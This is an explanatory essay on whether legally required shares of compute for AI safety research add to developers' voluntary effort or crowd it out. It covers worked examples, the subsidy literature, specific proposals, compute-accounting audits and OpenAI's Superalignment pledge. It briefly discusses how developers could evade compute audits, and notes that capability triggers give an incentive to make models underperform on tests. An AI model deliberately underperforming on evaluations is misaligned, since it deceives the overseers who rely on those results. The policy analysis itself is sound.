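# Whether mandated AI safety research adds to voluntary effort or crowds it out

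## What it means for a required safety share to add research

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, try to train them to act as their developers intend, and build tools to monitor them once they are running. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, already pay for some of this work, and no law sets the amount. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would set a legal minimum, or *floor*, for each developer's *safety share*, the fraction of its compute or research budget that goes to safety research.

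Suppose the law requires developers to spend 8 percent on safety research and one already spends 12. That developer could keep spending 12 percent, or it could cut back to 8 and still comply. If it cut back, the law would have raised spending at the developers that spent least and lowered it at the one that spent most. Total spending would rise only if the increases were larger than the cut.

No frontier developer has yet worked under a required safety share, so there is no direct evidence of its effect. But economists have studied a related question for decades, whether firms that receive public research money do more research or just spend less of their own, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

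### Compute as a research input

A required safety share could apply to money or to compute, the processing capacity of the chips that a developer owns or rents. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), suggests a minimum of perhaps 5 percent of compute at first and 25 percent later. Some safety research has always needed a lot of compute, either to experiment on large models or to monitor models in use more closely.

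The newer reason is that AI systems now do part of the research themselves, and running them takes chips. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter claiming, among other things, that these companies are close to fully automating AI research and development (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*). *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay on a proposed international slowdown of AI, estimates that avoiding the worst losses of control would take hundreds to thousands of years of progress at human speed. Enough fast AI agents might finish that work far sooner.

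If that is even roughly right, a share of compute is close to a share of the research staff, and managers can change it quickly. A developer that wanted to cut its safety research by a third used to have to dismiss or reassign people, who would complain. Now it can make much of that cut by moving chips to other work. A developer can easily expand its *safety compute* (the capacity that goes to safety research, including the AI systems that do the research) to meet a required minimum, but it can just as easily shrink it to that minimum.

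### Three developers and a floor of 8

Suppose three developers, Low, Middle and High, each have 100 units of compute. Without a law, they would put 2, 5 and 12 units into safety research, 19 in all. These amounts are their *baselines*. If a law then sets a floor of 8 units, it *binds* Low and Middle, whose baselines are lower, but not High.

If High stays at 12, the total rises to 28. The 9 extra units are the law's *additionality*, the amount by which real effort exceeds the baseline because of the law. If High drops to 8, the total is 24 and the additionality is 5. High's cut of 4 is *crowding out*, a fall in voluntary effort that the law causes. Economists call crowding out full if it cancels the whole gain and partial if it cancels only some of it, as here. When firms above the floor cut back towards it, as some Indian companies did after a law required them to spend 2 percent of profit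 on social causes, the crowding out is called a *ceiling effect*.

Low and Middle can also comply without doing more safety research. Each already does plenty of work that could loosely be called safety research, such as checking whether a model gives customers reliable answers, and can report it under the required heading. This is *relabelling*. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to have great trouble with it, because developers know far more about their own projects than regulators do and because most research probably mixes safety with capabilities (making models more able). Suppose High has dropped to 8, and Low and Middle relabel half of their combined 9-unit increase. Reported safety spending then rises by 5, but real safety spending rises by only 0.5.

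| Case | Low | Middle | High | Real total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 2 | 5 | 12 | 19 | |
| Floor of 8, High stays | 8 | 8 | 12 | 28 | +9 |
| Floor of 8, High drops to 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | +5 |
| Floor of 8, High drops, half of the increase relabelled | 5 | 6.5 | 8 | 19.5 | +0.5 |
| Floor of 5, High stays | 5 | 5 | 12 | 22 | +3 |
| Floor of 5, High drops to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | −4 |

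A floor of 5 binds only Low, since Middle is already at 5. It is the more dangerous floor if High also drops to 5, even though it looks cautious, because High then gives up 7 units while Low adds only 3. If every developer ends up exactly at the floor, the total rises only if the floor is above the average baseline, which is about 6.3 here.

The general formula is short. Let S be the sum of all the shortfalls below the floor and E the sum of all the excesses above it. If developers relabel a fraction r of the shortfall and the leaders withdraw a fraction c of the excess, then

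gain = (1 − r) × S − c × E.

With a floor of 8, S is 9 and E is 4, so even if High withdraws its whole excess, the gain stays positive as long as relabelling is below five ninths. With a floor of 5, S is 3 and E is 7, so the gain disappears once High drops from 12 to 9, even with no relabelling.

The example makes the law look better by assuming that the developers are the same size and that their budgets stay fixed. If High had 300 units and the same 12 percent share, its drop to 8 percent would remove 12 units of safety research while Low and Middle still added only 9, so the 8 percent floor would leave the industry with less safety research than before. If High instead doubled its compute to 200 units and put 16 of them into safety, its safety research would grow by a third while its share fell from 12 to 8 percent. Whether that is a ceiling effect depends on whether High would have kept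 its 12 percent share without the law, and so put 24 units into safety.

Voluntary effort can also rise. If High went to 14 to stay ahead of the others, or Middle overshot to 10, the extra would be *crowding in*, meaning voluntary effort beyond what the rule requires.

### The baseline is always an estimate

The example depends entirely on the numbers 2, 5 and 12. Nobody can observe them once a law is in force, and asking the firms is a poor substitute.

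*Measuring the Effects of Public Support Schemes on Firms' Innovation Activities* (Falk, 2006) compares what firms said they would have done without support with what other firms did after being refused it. Austria's main federal scheme for research support had sent a questionnaire to 3,652 applicant firms, and 1,298 replied. Among 711 firms that the scheme had never turned down, 13 percent said they would have carried out their project unchanged without support. Among 424 firms that it had turned down at least once, 22 percent had carried on unchanged. These are different firms, and refused projects may differ from funded ones, so the gap is not a clean measure of self-deception. Still, anyone relying on the hypothetical answers would have estimated the share of refused firms that carried on unchanged at little more than half its actual level.

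Falk sees reasons for bias in both directions, because firms that want support to continue may exaggerate its effect, while others may not like to admit that they depend on it. Similarly, an AI developer lobbying against a floor gains by saying that it would do the research anyway, but once the floor is law and the developer wants credit for complying, it gains by saying that it would not have done the research otherwise.

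Before-and-after comparisons have a different problem, which is that firms act early. In Falk's survey, even firms that received no support reported that the support system had changed how they did research. Falk's explanation is that they had redesigned their projects to meet the funding criteria and kept the new design whether or not they were funded. A developer that expects a floor can also adjust early. If Middle goes from 5 to 8 in the year before the law takes effect, an evaluator who uses that year as the baseline will credit the law with none of the increase.

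The baseline may also be falling. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) alleges that over two years each of the three leading developers walked back or worked around its own safety commitments. This claim concerns commitments, not spending, and ARI is arguing for a federal law. But suppose High would have gone from 12 to 8 without the law. The industry's baseline would then be 15, and a floor of 8 would still give 24. The law would add 9 units with no crowding out, even though High cut its safety research by a third after the law passed.

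### Spending, results and conduct

So far, "more research" has meant more spending, which economists call *input additionality*. *The Behavioural Additionality Dimension in Innovation Policies* (Antonioli and Marzucchi, 2010) reports a strict definition, often used for subsidies, in which the extra research spending must be larger than the subsidy. A mandate comes with no subsidy to subtract, so its input additionality is the real spending above the baseline, which was 9, 5 or 0.5 in the example.

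*Output additionality* is the part of the results that would not exist without the policy. Results can fall even when spending rises. Suppose that High, with its experienced team, gets three useful findings from each unit of spending, and Low and Middle get one. Before the law, the three produce 43 findings. If the law sets a floor of 8 units and all three spend exactly that, they produce 40, although they spend 5 more units in total. The three-to-one ratio is invented, but a developer that has put 12 percent into safety for years probably does get more from each unit than one that is hiring its first safety team because the law requires it.

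What a developer studies also matters. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the example of a long pause for safety research before the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Researchers would have had to throw away most of that work. A developer could fill its quota with studies of old, cheap models and still satisfy an auditor who counts chips. Antonioli and Marzucchi warn that even in ordinary innovation policy, the relationship between inputs and outputs is not simple, and that formal outputs such as patents miss much of what some firms do. Safety findings are even harder to count, because a test that finds nothing wrong can be a very valuable result or a sign that the test was bad.

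The third kind, *behavioural additionality*, covers changes in how a company does its research, such as choosing different projects, using different methods or starting earlier. The term needs some care, because Gök's *Evaluation of Behavioural Additionality of Innovation Policy* found at least four meanings in the scholarly literature, ranging from an extension of input additionality to a change in the firm's general conduct. The idea is still sound, and the OECD's *Government R&D Funding and Company Behaviour* urges evaluators to look at the conduct and direction of research as well as the amounts. An AI developer such as Low might start testing its models before release instead of after. The change could also be for the worse, because a floor measured in compute favours projects that use a lot of it. A developer may drop a clever project that needs little compute for a dull one that uses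 enough to fill the quota.

Falk's data suggest that firms' conduct changes more slowly than their research budgets. Firms in only one support scheme reported bigger projects and more of their own money spent on research, but a greater willingness to take risks or work with partners was clear only among firms in two or more schemes. The evidence is self-reported and concerns subsidies, but it is a reason not to expect a single required minimum for safety research to change a developer's habits in its first year.

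### Why a developer spends more than it must

In the simplest economic model, High does not react to the law. It chose 12 when it was free to choose anything, and a floor of 8 removes only options it had already turned down. The law can therefore produce a ceiling effect only by changing one of High's reasons for spending 12, and there are at least five such reasons.

1. **Product need.** Customers want a model that follows instructions and does not leak their data, and some safety research serves exactly that. A floor leaves this demand alone, so the motive should be the sturdiest of the five. It weakens if the law also makes developers publish their results: *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that companies then lose the incentive to do safety research, since competitors can use it too. It could grow stronger at Low, which would have to build a team and buy tools in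 order to comply and would then find each further project cheaper.

2. **Reputation.** Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon, and Dario Amodei's reputation*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic named the standing of its chief executive among the risks to investors in its stock-market filing. A company in that position has something to lose from looking careless. Under a floor every developer can call itself compliant, and the difference between 12 and 8 becomes hard to advertise. If the law makes developers publish their shares, however, a 12 in a column of 8s is the best advertisement High could ask for. Much may hang on this detail of the reporting rules.

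3. **Recruitment.** Frontier developers compete for a small pool of researchers with ever-growing pay packages, as Lawfare notes, and some of those researchers care a good deal about safety. Anthropic's own safeguards research lead resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that the world was in peril, The State of AI reports. A floor makes High less special as an employer, because Low now has safety jobs to offer. The same fact gives High a reason to hold on: if it cuts, its best people have somewhere to go.

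4. **Conviction.** Some founders believe that the research is necessary. Contrary Research quotes Dario Amodei on why the group that founded Anthropic left OpenAI: they thought that larger models would keep getting better and that something besides scale, alignment or safety, had to go with them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, here the responsible development of advanced AI. One might expect people with such beliefs to ignore a floor. They might also reason that rivals are now doing 9 more units of the work, so that their own last 4 matter less, or take the official 8 for an expert judgement of what is enough.

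5. **Hope of avoiding regulation.** Voluntary effort can persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, or at least shape the law that comes. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice all build on the safety frameworks that companies had already written for themselves. Once a floor passes, much of this motive disappears. What remains can pull either way: a developer may overshoot to head off a higher floor, or trim its spending so that nobody in the legislature concludes from its 12 percent that 12 percent is affordable.

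A mandate could also do the most good where firms fund safety out of conviction. Lawfare argues that even the most sincere commitments can give way under commercial pressure, and a floor eases some of that pressure by making rivals bear part of the same cost. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and wants such measures to cover the whole industry. Mowshowitz also thinks the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety, in which case there may be less conviction to protect than the company's history suggests. An article in Fast Company Middle East says that a well-set rule lets each firm invest knowing that the other must contribute too, while a weak rule aimed at companies that build on a large provider's model can give the provider "permission to withdraw effort". *The backfiring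 effect of weak AI safety regulation* uses a formal model of this relationship, in which the provider sets its spending on performance and safety before the downstream companies choose theirs.

How far High would cut depends on which of these motives explains its last 4 units of spending. If customers demand that spending, a floor of 8 changes little. If High spent the 4 units to keep legislators away, it will probably cut them within a budget cycle. Outsiders cannot tell from the total of 12 which motive applies, and managers at High may never have had to ask themselves.

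### A subsidy brings money and a mandate does not

The largest body of evidence on additionality concerns subsidies. Alonso-Borrego, Forcadell and colleagues (2012), in *Assessing the Effect of Public Subsidies on Firm R&D Investment*, reviewed 77 studies, of which about 60 percent found that public money added to private research spending. Subsidies and mandates work too differently for these results to predict how AI developers would respond to a required safety share.

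David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, explain how a subsidy works. A firm ranks its possible research projects from most to least profitable and funds them in that order. Funding becomes more expensive as the firm uses up its own earnings and has to borrow, so it stops where the expected return on the next project equals the cost of paying for it. A subsidy lowers the cost of funding or raises the return on projects, so the firm funds more of them. The subsidy adds no research when the government pays for a project the firm would have run anyway and the firm cuts its own spending to match.

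A mandate doesn't make any project more profitable or reduce the cost of funding it. It requires Low to go from 2 units to 8, and Low values each of the 6 extra units at less than it costs. Low will therefore want to meet the requirement as cheaply as possible, and the cheapest way is to relabel other work as safety research. Subsidies usually crowd out private research when firms use public money in place of their own. High receives no money under the mandate, so it can't do this, and a high rate of crowding out among subsidised firms is not evidence that High would cut its research.

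Good results from subsidies do not carry over easily either. Ugur and Trushin (2022), in *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, studied 43,650 British firms from 1998 to 2012 and found that subsidies raised research spending among small and young firms. Subsidies had no significant effect at large, old and research-intensive firms, which received over 85 percent of the money. Ugur and Trushin attribute the difference to the gap between what a firm spends and what it would like to spend, which is wide at firms that are short of funds and narrow at those that would invest with or without help. Low may have no such gap. If it spends 2 because it wants to, its spending falls short only of what the legislature wants, and evidence from firms that were short of cash hardly applies to it.

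Frontier developers are not obviously short of cash. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, though its compute commitments came to roughly $800 billion and it would need more. Chips are scarcer, and Low must take its 6 extra units from serving customers, which would reduce revenue, or from training better models, which would make it fall behind rivals. Some advocates want to divert resources from training. The Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, has proposed incentives to move compute and talent out of dangerous kinds of automated AI research once that research passes a risk threshold, with safety research as one of the permitted destinations. A floor on a fixed stock of chips forces a firm to change its other plans, which a subsidy need not do. The better those plans look, the harder the developer will search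 for a way round the floor.

One finding from the subsidy literature does apply here. David and colleagues point out that when research inputs are scarce, a policy that raises demand for them also raises their price, so the same spending buys less research. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so if Low and Middle both have to build up their teams in the year the law takes effect, they will bid for people High employs. If the floor applies to research budgets, High's 12 units may soon buy only as much work as 11 used to. High would then be doing less safety research without having decided to cut any, and its reported share would stay the same.

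## Proposals to require a safety share from AI developers

In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). This was an appeal, not a draft law. "Ethical use" is a broad term that would presumably cover work on privacy or biased outputs, so a developer could reach a third with much less research on loss of control than the figure suggests.

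A third of research compute is also less than it looks next to later proposals, because most of those take their share from all of a developer's compute, including the chips that serve customers. In Gan's reference case, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. A third of the research compute is then about 18 percent of all compute. A floor of 25 percent of all compute would require more, equal to about 45 percent of the research compute. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent applied instead to the compute that the company had secured by that date.

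### A floor that developers meet by publishing

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project worked out a minimum safety share in much more detail, as one of several ways to slow frontier AI. Developers would have to use at least about 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least about 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most about 5 percent for making models more capable. They could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

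Donating compute would suit Low, the developer in the earlier example that spends 2 units on safety and has no team to run 6 more. It also makes relabelling harder, since Low's engineers would not use the donated chips. But a nonprofit that used to rent chips with grants would now get them free, and its funders might send the grants elsewhere. Part of Low's 6 units would then replace compute that philanthropists were already funding.

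A regulator who enforces an ordinary floor has to decide which research counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project proposes checking for publication instead. Suppose Low thinks of a training method that would put it two months ahead of its rivals. Low would pay for the same chips whether it developed the method privately or as safety research, but it would have to publish the safety research, so Middle and High would get the method free and the lead would disappear. Low is therefore better off using its other compute for such projects. An auditor then only has to check that the results were published, which is much easier than judging their purpose.

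The minimum would start at about 5 percent, which the group considers tolerable even if developers in effect spent all of it on capabilities. By default, a developer would publish the results of every job it ran on this compute, along with the code, apart from pre-approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would see the full records and be told to ensure that any capability progress was disclosed. Regulators would adjust these rules until they produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum towards 25 percent.

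The reasoning is stronger for research that would give one developer a lead than for research that helps every developer. Under a floor of 8, Low must spend 8 units on research it will publish. If it has no use for safety findings, it may prefer a method that makes all models cheaper to run, because it saves money even though its rivals do too. The rule is also weaker if developers can publish late, since a developer that waits a year keeps much of its lead. The AI Futures Project does not expect the rule to work perfectly. In its projections for the 25 percent minimum, the safety compute speeds up capabilities as much as another 5 percent of all compute would. That is a fifth of the safety allocation, and it doubles the capability research that the plan would otherwise allow.

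Publication also makes the research less relevant. A developer that must publish everything will not want to run safety experiments on its production code and newest algorithms, because publication would reveal them. It will use something older or simpler, and the findings may not hold for the models it sells. Allowing redactions eases this problem, but auditors must then again judge whether the hidden work makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project considers a rule without publication competitive with its own. Under that rule, auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate what the developer stood to gain from any capability insights, and the regulator would adjust the floor accordingly.

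The group would ideally limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating the danger each developer creates. But it thinks compute minimums have one advantage, because a government cannot easily use a uniform percentage to punish a company it dislikes. It also worries that a developer under a risk limit would focus on keeping near-term risk low and neglect long-run safety research, which a minimum could help support. For now it recommends a pilot with a minimum of 5 to 20 percent, partly so that developers and officials can work out the publication rules.

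### Audited accounts of compute

Enforcing a required safety share means measuring how developers use their compute. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. The auditors would check that the compute they know about matches the reported split and that the developer has no undisclosed compute. Otherwise, a developer could meet any required percentage on its disclosed compute while running other work in a hidden data centre.

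*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) sets out a procedure for this. The developer logs every job with its chip-hours, the person or account responsible, and the code or data involved. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The developer then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also publishes descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, which it picks at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

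The random sample is an inexpensive and fairly strong check. If a tenth of the compute under the non-capability heading went to capability research, 30 independent draws would have a 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent, chance of including at least one such project. If only 2 percent were mislabelled, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the project from the developer's own description.

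This plan caps capability research and sets no minimum for safety. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, likewise calls such a cap the restriction the group is most excited about. Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year.

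Safety research can grow under a cap on capability research, even without a required minimum of its own. In an example from Dean and Larsen, a developer at full speed puts 64 percent of its compute into capability research and 4 percent into non-capability research. With pacing, capability research falls to 19 percent and non-capability research rises to 11 percent. Of the 45 points that leave capability research, about 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers that screen for misuse, and 7 to non-capability research (the sum is off by a point because of rounding). Non-capability research nearly triples, although it gets less than a sixth of the freed compute.

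Dean and Larsen count any work that has some positive effect on capabilities as capability research, even if it also makes models safer. This closes a loophole, but it means that research with both effects counts against the same cap as research that only makes models more capable. A developer close to the cap might well drop the mixed project first.

Measurement error is a bigger problem for a small minimum than for a cap. Dean and Larsen argue that a determined developer could cheat their basic method, but that extra measures could hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points of all compute, an auditor could not reliably tell a developer that met a 5 percent minimum from one that did no safety research at all.

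### Triggers and incentives

The pseudonymous writer ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes tying the share to AI capability as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Developers would commit to devoting 25 percent of compute to safety by the time scores reach 205, and more as scores rose further. For comparison, ptd gives the model GPT-6 Astra a score of 169. If developers don't commit, ptd wants governments to pressure them.

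The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety accounts for at least 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital cost, according to ptd's sources. To set the trigger, ptd compares the $700 billion in damage from the Chernobyl disaster with the damage from arguably the most damaging AI attack so far, about $3 to 6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. The 36-point rise from 169 to 205 is then 7.2 doublings, which multiplies the $3 to 6 billion by nearly 150, to roughly $440 to 880 billion.

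ptd calls this heavily simplified, and it is. The nuclear figure covers building a safe plant, so its closest counterpart in AI is safeguards and monitoring, not research. A trigger also gives developers a reason to make their models underperform on tests, although the AI Futures Project thinks that auditors could probably detect this. ptd also concedes that 25 percent is far too little so close to AI that surpasses top experts, which one forecast puts at a score of 210. The number is there because companies might actually agree to it.

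The Institute for Progress would not set a minimum share for safety research. It would instead offer incentives for moving compute out of dangerous AI research. A developer could collect these without doing more safety research, because they would also reward moving compute to other uses. Like any subsidy, they might also pay for moves a company would have made anyway.

### Developers already above the minimum

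The AI Futures Project's proposal does not address developers that already exceed its minimum. The Bengio call for "at least" a third allows developers to do more but gives them no reason to. How much this matters for High, which puts 12 of its 100 units into safety, depends on where the minimum is set.

| Proposal | Requirement | Enforcement | Consequence for High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and co-authors | A third of research budgets, about 18 units on Gan's split | Public appeal | Would have to add 6 |
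| AI Futures Project, opening stage | 5 percent of all compute, with results published | Auditors inside the company | Could drop to 5 |
| AI Futures Project, later stage | 25 percent of all compute, with results published | Auditors inside the company | Would have to add 13 |
| Dean and Larsen | A cap on capability research, no safety minimum | Audited public accounts | No minimum to drop to |
| ptd | 25 percent of compute at an ECI of 205, then more | Commitments or government pressure | Could drop until the trigger nears, then would have to add 13 |
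| Institute for Progress | No minimum | Incentives | Depends on what earns the reward |

With a 25 percent minimum, this example has no ceiling effect, because Low, Middle and High are all below the minimum. Their shortfalls total 56 units, and the main worry becomes relabelling capability research as safety research, since each developer must report so much more safety work. An opening minimum of 5 percent limits the damage from relabelling, but it is low enough for High's cut to outweigh Low's increase.

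A firm schedule would help, because High would have little reason to shrink a programme this year that it will need next year under a 25 percent floor. But the AI Futures Project makes the increase depend on how the first stage goes, so High could not count on it. An increase tied to an index, as in ptd's plan, is easier to foresee, at least for a developer that knows how its next model scores.

Only published research counts under the publication rule, so High could comply by publishing 5 of its 12 units, and nothing would protect the other 7. Alongside a limit on which models may do AI research, the AI Futures Project also floats a variant that would ban safety research outside the transparent allocation. High would then have to publish all 12 units or drop whatever it wanted to keep private. Because 70 percent of compute must serve customers, no developer could put more than 30 percent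 into safety, even if it gave up capability research.

Larsen and Dean come closest to offering High a benefit. They hope that developers that slow down voluntarily will set off a "race to the top" once competitors and the public can trust a company's figures. Lifland considers publishing the figures desirable but not strictly necessary, because auditors can verify a split without publication. But High's 12 percent can improve its reputation only if the figures are public.

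An incentive like the one the Institute for Progress proposes could in principle reward High for its thirteenth unit as readily as Low for its third. But if it rewards only compute moved out of dangerous research, a developer that never used compute for such research would receive nothing.

### Where the extra compute would come from

A floor fixes how much compute safety research gets, but not whether that compute comes from capability research or from customers. Gan models this choice for a single developer that divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it surpasses top experts at nearly everything, which lasts 18 months with the 50/5/45 reference split.

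Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the danger at every later moment shrinks by the factor e^(−S). Adding 0.69 to S therefore halves all the danger still to come. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe, here an irreversible loss of human control over AI, is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

The speed at which knowledge grows depends on the safety share. Relative to the reference case, and with s in percent, it is

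y = ½ + ½ √(s/5).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer also learns from studying models it has released. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Compared with a 5 percent safety share, a 10 percent share speeds up learning by about a fifth, and a 25 percent share speeds it up by 62 percent.

Gan then lets the regulator reduce the services customers receive during the 18 months by up to 11.5 percent. The value of compute to customers grows with its square root, so the last units matter least, and customers' share can fall from 45 to about 35 percent. Safety research's share rises from 5 to nearly 15 percent. The developer does better still by spending more of this safety compute early, because knowledge gained early protects for more of the period. With that timing, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or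 from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. In both cases H falls by about half, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15.

The regulator could take the compute from capability research instead. That gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability arrives, but it delays the finished AI and any benefit to customers. Halving the research share postpones completion by only 4.1 months, because the stock of chips keeps growing.

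A safety share can take compute from customers or from capability research. Which option removes more danger per unit of lost service depends mostly on how much compute can move to customers once capability research ends. If all of it can, finishing that research early is valuable because it frees compute for customers, and taking compute from customers removes more danger per unit of lost service (0.084 against 0.062). If none of it can, taking compute from capability research removes more (0.111 against 0.084).

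In Gan's main case, developers thus take safety compute from customers, while the AI Futures Project's 70 percent customer minimum would force them to take it from capability research. Gan's own figures give the AI Futures Project some support. According to one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that large, a developer would lose less by taking safety compute from capability research, even if customers could use all the compute freed from that research.

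The inputs are mostly assumptions. Gan labels the 50/5/45 split as assumed and compares it with Anthropic's figure of about 6 percent of its research compute spent on safety in one week of 2026, which would be closer to 4 percent of all its compute. The 75 percent is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan tuned the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower that figure to 40 percent.

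Gan also assumes compliance. The regulator can see every use of compute and enforce the split, the developer has no aims of its own, and rivals only limit delay. The safety share cannot fall below 5 percent. These assumptions make crowding out and relabelling impossible, so all of the roughly ten extra percentage points add to safety research. If the developer relabelled half of them, learning would speed up by 20 percent instead of 36, before counting any capability research in the relabelled half. A floor of 5 percent would change nothing in the model, because the developer already meets it.

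### What the law requires at the end of 2026

*What Are Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the US think tank Third Way, lists frontier developers' main duties under existing laws. The EU's AI Act requires copyright policies, summaries of training data and other technical documentation, and adds cybersecurity and reporting duties for models that pose a systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect whistleblowers and require incident reports and transparency reports that include risk assessments. Illinois's SB 315 also requires safety frameworks and reports. SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. None of these duties is to devote a minimum share of compute or budget to safety, so a developer like Low could apparently meet them with its 2 units.

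SB 53 could still produce the first official document that includes a safety share. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their compute accounts in the frameworks that the law requires, so that misreporting can be punished. They want the accounts to move later to financial disclosures or a regulation with real liability. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

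The federal government has relied on promises. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that President Trump published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September 2026. Its four points concern internal controls and independent audits. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

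*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by the end of December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board-level review. The listed commitments don't specify the size of the safety team or its share of compute. Auditors could one day check such a share, however, and the AI Futures Project advises the government and companies to settle what access auditors would need before any rule depends on it.

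## What companies spend when the share is only a pledge

How much a mandatory minimum adds depends on how much safety research developers would do without it, and they publish little that would help estimate this. In 2023, OpenAI made the best-known voluntary pledge to devote a share of its resources to safety, and by most accounts it delivered only a small part of what it promised.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

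On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It said the team's work would add to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, but did not say how much compute that existing work used.

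OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, however fast its capacity grew afterwards. Suppose it had 100 units in the first year and doubled its capacity every year, to 800 in the fourth. If OpenAI spread 20 units evenly over the four years, the team would get 5 units a year, which is 5 percent of capacity in the first year and 0.6 percent in the fourth. On a more generous reading, the team would get 20 units every year, and its share would fall from 20 percent to 2.5 percent. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it reported the pledge, so its readers could reasonably have expected a fifth of everything OpenAI acquired by 2027, or 160 units in the fourth year alone.

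Nobody had told the Superalignment team how to calculate the 20 percent either, according to a person familiar with the team's work cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. It could have meant 20 percent a year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted compute that other teams used.

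Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and senior executives routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. Five of the six said access got worse after November 2023, when the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, and other OpenAI board members briefly dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The sixth said the problems had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

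Two years later, an investigation in The New Yorker by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, reported estimates from four people who worked on or closely with the team. They put its actual resources at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

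The 1 to 2 percent and the 20 percent have different denominators, so comparing them directly doesn't show that OpenAI delivered a tenth or less of what it pledged. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled since July 2023, 1 to 2 percent of it would equal 2 to 4 percent of the original stock. That is still short of 5 percent a year, though not by a factor of ten. It would even have satisfied the pledge if most of the compute was due in the fourth year, and a pledge loose enough to allow that reading is hard to break before its last year.

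The promise also helped OpenAI keep people, at least for a while, before it delivered any compute. The other co-leader, Jan Leike, told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". By the same account, when Leike complained about the missing compute, a senior executive replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and reassigned its members. Kahn's sources thought Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing at the company to win arguments about compute. If that is right, the team's share of compute depended as much on his influence as on the company's belief in the work.

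This evidence doesn't show whether the pledge added research. The team drew in part on an earlier alignment group, whose share of compute is unknown. If that group had been getting half a percent, then 1 to 2 percent was an increase, and the pledge added research even though OpenAI broke it. If the group had already been getting 2 percent, the pledge added nothing except perhaps some new staff. The 20 percent figure doesn't help answer the question, because no one ever spent that much.

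### What followed at OpenAI

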